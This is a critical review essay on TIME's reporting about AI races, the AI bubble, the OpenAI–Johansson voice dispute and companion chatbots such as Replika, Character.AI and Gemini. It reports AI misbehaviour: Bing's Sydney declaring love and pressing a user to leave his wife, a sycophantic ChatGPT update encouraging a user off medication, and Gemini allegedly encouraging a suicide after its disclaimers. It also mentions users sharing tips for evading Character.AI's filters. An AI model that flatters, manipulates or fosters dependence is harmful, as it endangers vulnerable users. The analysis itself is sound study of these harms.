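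Chow and Perrigo use "arms race" for two different contests. The phrase fits the competition over search engines quite well, because Microsoft had a lot to gain by being early and the likely harm from haste was an embarrassing answer. It is much less clear that the phrase fits the pursuit of AGI. The two journalists were warning against haste, but Grace's concern was that the phrase helps companies claim they have no choice. Grace (2026) returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, with a better image of how a real race can still be unwise. Several cities are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that an enemy will get one first, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

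Grace also said that people can agree to slow down. Some of the leading competitors now want help doing so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, the presidential adviser whom Chow had profiled, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. Sacks may be right about some of the motives, but the leaders' request still fits the cover story's account of companies that struggle to slow down alone.

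### A useful technology and a financial bubble

Chow and Perrigo argued that AI would not fade as crypto and the metaverse had, because it was already useful to consumers and was improving fast. They also wrote that a financial bubble was growing around it. Both claims can be true, since investors lost fortunes on railways and internet companies that changed the world. But readers could easily have taken "this time is different" as reassurance about investing in AI as well.

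The claim about usefulness was stronger than the article's evidence for it. Many of ChatGPT's first users were merely curious, and crypto had also attracted millions of people. Better evidence came later, when people began paying for ChatGPT in large numbers, as few ever did for the metaverse.

The bubble has not burst in almost four years. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on AI, and that the building boom had left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they brought in. Revenue has also grown enormously, and the writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual rate at $100 billion by July 2026. A crash could still come, but anyone who sold AI shares in early 2023 because of the supposed bubble missed a huge rise. The article called the AI boom a bubble but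 didn't explain how to tell a bubble from a boom that would pay off.

### OpenAI and Scarlett Johansson

By 2024 Chow could compare the companies' promises with their behavior. On 21 May TIME published his article on OpenAI's dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI had demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT the week before, and many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Johansson as the chatbot in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the film's title. Johansson said she had turned down his request to voice the product. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), and OpenAI withdrew the voice.

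Chow sees the episode as part of a pattern in which OpenAI acts first and deals with permission later. His best evidence is OpenAI's own statement to Britain's House of Lords that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. He also cites lawsuits by authors and *The New York Times*, former colleagues' complaints that Altman had misled them, and the resignation of Jan Leike, who said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The lawsuits were still only allegations, so they are better evidence that OpenAI had made enemies than that it had done wrong. Other coverage, including Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024), drew a similar conclusion about trust.

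Chow goes too far about the voice itself. He reports OpenAI's denial, but then states as fact that the company "simply hired an actress that sounded like her". Altman says in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) that the company cast Sky's actor before it approached Johansson. According to OpenAI's timeline, the actor recorded the voice in the summer of 2023 and Altman contacted Johansson that September. The day after Chow's article, *The Washington Post* reported on documents and interviews that supported this order. OpenAI could still have chosen the actor for the resemblance, and Altman's post makes the suspicion reasonable, but Johansson's refusal was not the reason the company hired her.

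The timing also affects Chow's legal comparison. He mentions the singer Tom Waits, who won about $2.5 million from the snack company Frito-Lay because it had deliberately imitated his voice in an advertisement. Johansson would also have had to show that the imitation was deliberate, since a coincidental resemblance would not have been enough.

### The review of 2024

On 30 December 2024 Chow reviewed the year in *How the Benefits—and Harms—of AI Grew in 2024* (TIME, 2024). The "arms race" in this article is over data centres and other infrastructure. Nvidia's share price had nearly tripled, and some market watchers worried that the world economy depended too much on a handful of companies. The cover story had mostly predicted harms, but this article covers actual cases alongside the year's technical successes. Chow describes AI's use in war, deepfakes in elections and the death of a teenager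 who had become obsessed with a chatbot.

He is less demanding about the successes. He writes that Google DeepMind achieved "silver-medal results at a prestigious math competition", the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system did earn that score, but people first translated the problems into a formal language for it, and it took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. He also says that ChatGPT "passed a Stanford-administered Turing test". In the usual Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The Stanford researchers instead compared ChatGPT's answers to a personality questionnaire and its choices in economic games with those of thousands of people. AI has since gone far beyond what either test measured, but a sentence of explanation in each case would have helped readers judge the result.

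Between the two articles, on 27 June 2024, TIME announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI covering 101 years of archives. The magazine disclosed the deal under a profile of Johansson later that year, but Chow's review, which discusses OpenAI's products and its $6.6 billion fundraising, does not appear to mention it. Nothing suggests that the deal softened his coverage, and Chow writes in the review that OpenAI "endured many criticisms over safety", but TIME should still have disclosed the deal there. Chow ends by asking whether the growing power of people like Musk and Altman is good for the world, and answers only that there was plenty of evidence of both benefits and "overwhelming risks and harms".

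## People who fall in love with chatbots

A week after the cover story, TIME published Chow's *AI-Human Romances Are Flourishing* (2023). It is about companion chatbots, which are designed or used as friends, partners or confidants. Some users had fallen in love with theirs, and Chow expected this to happen more often as the programs improved. He thought chatbots could comfort lonely people, but he feared that users would become dependent and that whoever ran the program could take advantage of them.

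Chow's examples show that some people had grown attached to virtual partners before the generative AI boom. The BBC reported in 2013 that some men preferred their virtual girlfriends in the Japanese video game *LovePlus* to dating real women. Xiaoice, which Microsoft researchers in Asia created in 2014 as a flirtatious 18-year-old, had attracted hundreds of millions of users, mostly Chinese men. Generative AI added a partner that could respond to almost anything the user typed.

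### Replika and Character.AI

Eugenia Kuyda launched the app Replika in 2017 as a supportive friend who would always be there. At first it mostly followed a script. As the company moved to generative AI, Replika replied more freely, and people began to seek romance and sex from it. The company then sold erotic role play in a $70 tier. Vice, which Chow cites, reported that Replika had helped many people cope with social anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, but that it had sexually harassed some users.

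In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority told Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of the risks to children. Soon afterwards Kuyda removed the romantic features, and many long-term users were distraught. One wrote on Reddit that it was like being in love with someone who "got a damn lobotomy", and a moderator described grief, anxiety and despair in the group.

Chow took all this from Vice and Reddit, and he quotes no Replika user he interviewed himself. Reuters' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), published about three weeks later, did better. It introduces Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who had temporarily closed his business during the pandemic and was lonely at home. He designed a pink-haired Replika called Lily Rose, and the friendship soon became romantic and then erotic. Butterworth is only one man, but readers learn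 who he was and how the relationship began, which they can't learn from an anonymous post.

Chow's warning is mainly about people who stay with a chatbot too long, but the clearest distress in his article came from users who had lost one. The Italian regulator wanted to protect children, but the company's response hurt paying adults. Replika restored erotic role play for its earlier customers in March 2023. In 2025 the regulator fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million, partly because the app had not checked users' ages.

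Character.AI was newer and looked more like entertainment. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched it in September 2022. Users could talk to imitations of Elon Musk, Socrates or the Nintendo villain Bowser, or build their own characters. Shazeer told *The Washington Post* that he hoped to help "millions of people who are feeling isolated or lonely". The company used filters to limit sexual conversations. Users posted many tips on Reddit for getting around them, and other adults complained that the filters had ruined their characters.

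The minimum age was 16 in the European Union and 13 elsewhere. Chow pointed out that a 14-year-old could therefore stumble into a conversation with a chatbot that sexually harassed them. This is the most valuable observation in the article because the danger is specific, anyone could check it, and the company could have done something about it.

### Why a chatbot declares its love

Chow describes most chatbots as "advanced autocomplete machines" that give people the answers they want to hear. He combines two causes. An affectionate conversation makes an affectionate reply more likely, and training on people's ratings leads the program to produce replies that please them.

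That second cause can be powerful. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. TIME (2025) reported that the chatbot agreed with users so readily that it seemed to encourage one user, who had stopped taking medication, to pursue a "spiritual awakening journey". OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Chow's main example of the first cause is the chatbot in Microsoft's new Bing, which the company had rushed to release to compete with Google. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation with it. After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. It then insisted that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife.

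David Auerbach, a technologist with a forthcoming book on digital networks, told Chow that Roose had steered the program toward its declaration of love. Auerbach pointed to the moment when Roose told the program that he liked and trusted it, and asked for a secret. The transcript strongly supports Auerbach. Well before the declaration, Roose had asked whether the chatbot suffered from anxiety and what its "shadow self" was like, using Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of the personality. He urged it to be "as unfiltered as possible" and praised it for being vulnerable. In novels and films, conversations like this often end in a confession of love. Roose wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere", though he acknowledged pushing the program out of its comfort zone.

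Auerbach also said that people can lead a chatbot down whatever path they like, but Roose could not get this one to stop declaring its love. He told it that he was happily married and tried to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love. This was probably because a chatbot bases its replies on its own earlier messages as well as the user's, and by then its messages were full of declarations of love. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why it had happened but that the length of the conversation may have contributed.

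Auerbach explained the program, but Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, was more interested in its users. Character.AI displayed a reminder above every chat that everything the characters said was made up. Sap doubted it would help much. People respond to language socially, he said, and a chatbot's use of it is "kind of like hijacking our social emotional systems". Roose, for example, knew roughly how these programs worked and knew that Sydney was not conscious, but he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

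Auerbach also worried that a cult could use a chatbot to recruit people with problems. Sap worried that a company whose product feels like a friend could sell people a great deal, because recommendations from loved ones are very effective in marketing. These were predictions, and Chow reported no case of either. But Replika's paid tier shows that a company could earn money directly from attachment, and a subscription business benefits when customers stay, whether or not staying is good for them.

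### TIME's interview with a chatbot

Chow also reports that TIME talked to a Character.AI imitation of Bella Poarch, a singer and TikTok star. When asked about its greatest fear, the chatbot wrote that someone could erase it, so it had to "work very hard to remain relevant". It wrote that people "100%" developed unhealthy attachments to it, and that this happened very often. When TIME asked whether its need to stay relevant made the problem worse, the chatbot agreed and described "a vicious cycle" in which it sought approval and people became more attached.

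The exchange is entertaining but almost worthless as evidence about the chatbot's motives or its users. A program that continues the tone of a conversation will sound like an anxious celebrity if the questions are about fear and dependence. The last question even supplied the motive that the chatbot then confirmed. The chatbot had no survey of its users to draw on, so "very often" was just a plausible phrase. A few lines later, Chow quotes Character.AI's reminder that everything is made up, but he doesn't apply it to his own magazine's interview.

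### How common the attachment is

The Reddit posts are better evidence, because real people presumably wrote most of them. One user said it was hard to stop talking to "something that feels so real". But people who join a forum about a chatbot are likely to be among its keenest users. Chow concludes from such groups that "many people" used Character.AI only for sex and intimacy. That may be true, but he couldn't say whether these people made up 1% of its users or 50%.

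Later surveys give a rough idea of the scale. *How AI Chatbots Create Artificial Intimacy* cites a 2025 survey by Brigham Young University in which 19% of American adults said they had chatted with an AI romantic partner. Of those, 21% agreed that they preferred talking to AI over a real person. The 19% includes people who tried it once as a joke, so it is a poor measure of love or dependence. The same page cites a survey by Joi AI, which sells AI companions. In that survey, 80% of young adults said they would marry a chatbot, a result that is hard to take seriously.

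Strong attachment seems rare among users of ordinary chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was still over a million people. The share is probably much higher on apps that sell companionship.

The best study so far of whether chatbots make people more or less lonely is a randomized experiment that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject they chose.

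On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end of the study but socialized slightly less with other people. Those assigned personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than those given a free choice, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot, contrary to what Chow's article would lead readers to expect. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and socialized less.

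The last result fits Chow's "lonely cycle" but can't establish that it exists. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the subject, but not how much people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness would have fallen without one. The study also used ChatGPT rather than Replika, and the researchers had not recruited people who were already in love with a chatbot.

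There is also decent evidence for the benefit Chow mentions. In experiments that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues published in 2025, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and it kept helping over a week. That is a benefit for someone with nobody to talk to that evening, but a week is too short to show whether the person then makes fewer human friends.

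### Megan Garcia and Character.AI

In February 2024, a year after the romance article, a 14-year-old boy in Florida named Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. He had become obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. Chow's profile of his mother, Megan Garcia, appeared in August 2025 as part of TIME's annual list of influential people in AI. The online version calls the death one of the gravest "AI-related tragedies to date". The two-sentence print version says that Garcia turned to activism and sued Character.AI, and that the company says it has introduced stricter guardrails.

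Garcia filed her lawsuit in October 2024. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports her case, alleges that Setzer's mental health began to suffer soon after he downloaded the app. It says he lost sleep, had problems at school and withdrew from people, while chatbots sent him romantic messages and at least once urged him to stay "loyal". Setzer had also been struggling with his mental health, and it is very hard to tell from the outside how much a chatbot causes such a crisis and how much an unhappy teenager turns to one for comfort.

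Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech shielded it. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) explains that the court let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, but declined to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The case could therefore continue, but it never reached a verdict because in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle. Google was a defendant because of its close ties to the start-up. It had licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, rehired both founders. The agreement covered cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* says that the terms were not public. No court has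 found that a Character.AI chatbot caused a death.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer whom Garcia contacted in May 2024, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Misaligned* (2026) that about 250 people had since approached her organisation about harm they attribute to chatbots, including self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence. That number is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show how common the harm is, because it includes only people who contacted a campaigning lawyer.

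Character.AI first responded by adding to the kind of measure Sap had doubted. In a statement to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy for *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, the company listed more prominent disclaimers, a notice about time spent on the app and a smaller choice of characters for under-18s. In October 2025 it went much further and announced a ban on "open-ended conversations" for under-18s, which TIME called "a huge pivot". The ban dealt with the problem Chow had raised more than two and a half years earlier, if the company could tell who was under 18.

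Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). When Chow wrote about it in 2023, it was trying to raise $250 million. The winning bid for the platform at auction in December 2026 was just over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. A court still has to approve the sale. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was less than three weeks old. Harrison Dupré (2026) identifies its backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

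Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI because it included users' data. They say the data covers the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts and data. Adults' data will go to the new owner. In his article, Chow considered how a company might use intimacy to sell things, but not that it might sell the intimate conversations themselves. The Italian order he described concerned personal data, which hinted at this possibility.

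### The lawsuit over Gemini

Chow noted in 2023 that chatbots could become romantic with users even if nobody had designed them to. His report of 4 March 2026, *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, covers a lawsuit alleging that this happened with Gemini, Google's general-purpose chatbot. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He died by suicide that October. His father's complaint alleges that Gemini told Gavalas it loved him, drew him into an imaginary conspiracy, sent him on armed missions and finally encouraged him to kill himself.

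Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini had said it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". According to the complaint, Gemini said no when Gavalas asked directly whether they were role-playing. Both accounts may be partly right. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* reports that *The Wall Street Journal* reviewed the transcripts and found that Gemini gave these reminders but then resumed the story. If so, the reminders did little good, because Gemini went on to contradict them. The complaint also says that Google's systems flagged 38 of his messages as sensitive and that nobody intervened.

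This article is much more careful than the one from 2023. Chow attributes the claims to the complaint, prints Google's replies, and reports facts that don't help the family's case, including Gavalas's difficult divorce and his arrest on a domestic violence charge months before he used Gemini. He also found a useful outside expert, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Google had made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent that August, and Bogen said safeguards seem to weaken as conversations grow longer, much as Microsoft's Scott had suspected about Sydney.

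Chow leaves one disagreement unexplored. Joseph Miller, director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told him that the case was "a fundamental alignment problem" and that people can't control AI. The complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2026), says the opposite: "This was not a malfunction." It accuses Google of designing Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency", which is close to the worry about incentives in Chow's 2023 article. Miller's view implies that Google needs better tests and better control of its models. Better control would not help much if the complaint is right, because the product was already doing what Google wanted. The chat logs alone can't settle this. The best evidence would be Google's internal records of why it gave Gemini a lifelike voice and a lasting memory, and what it knew about the risks.
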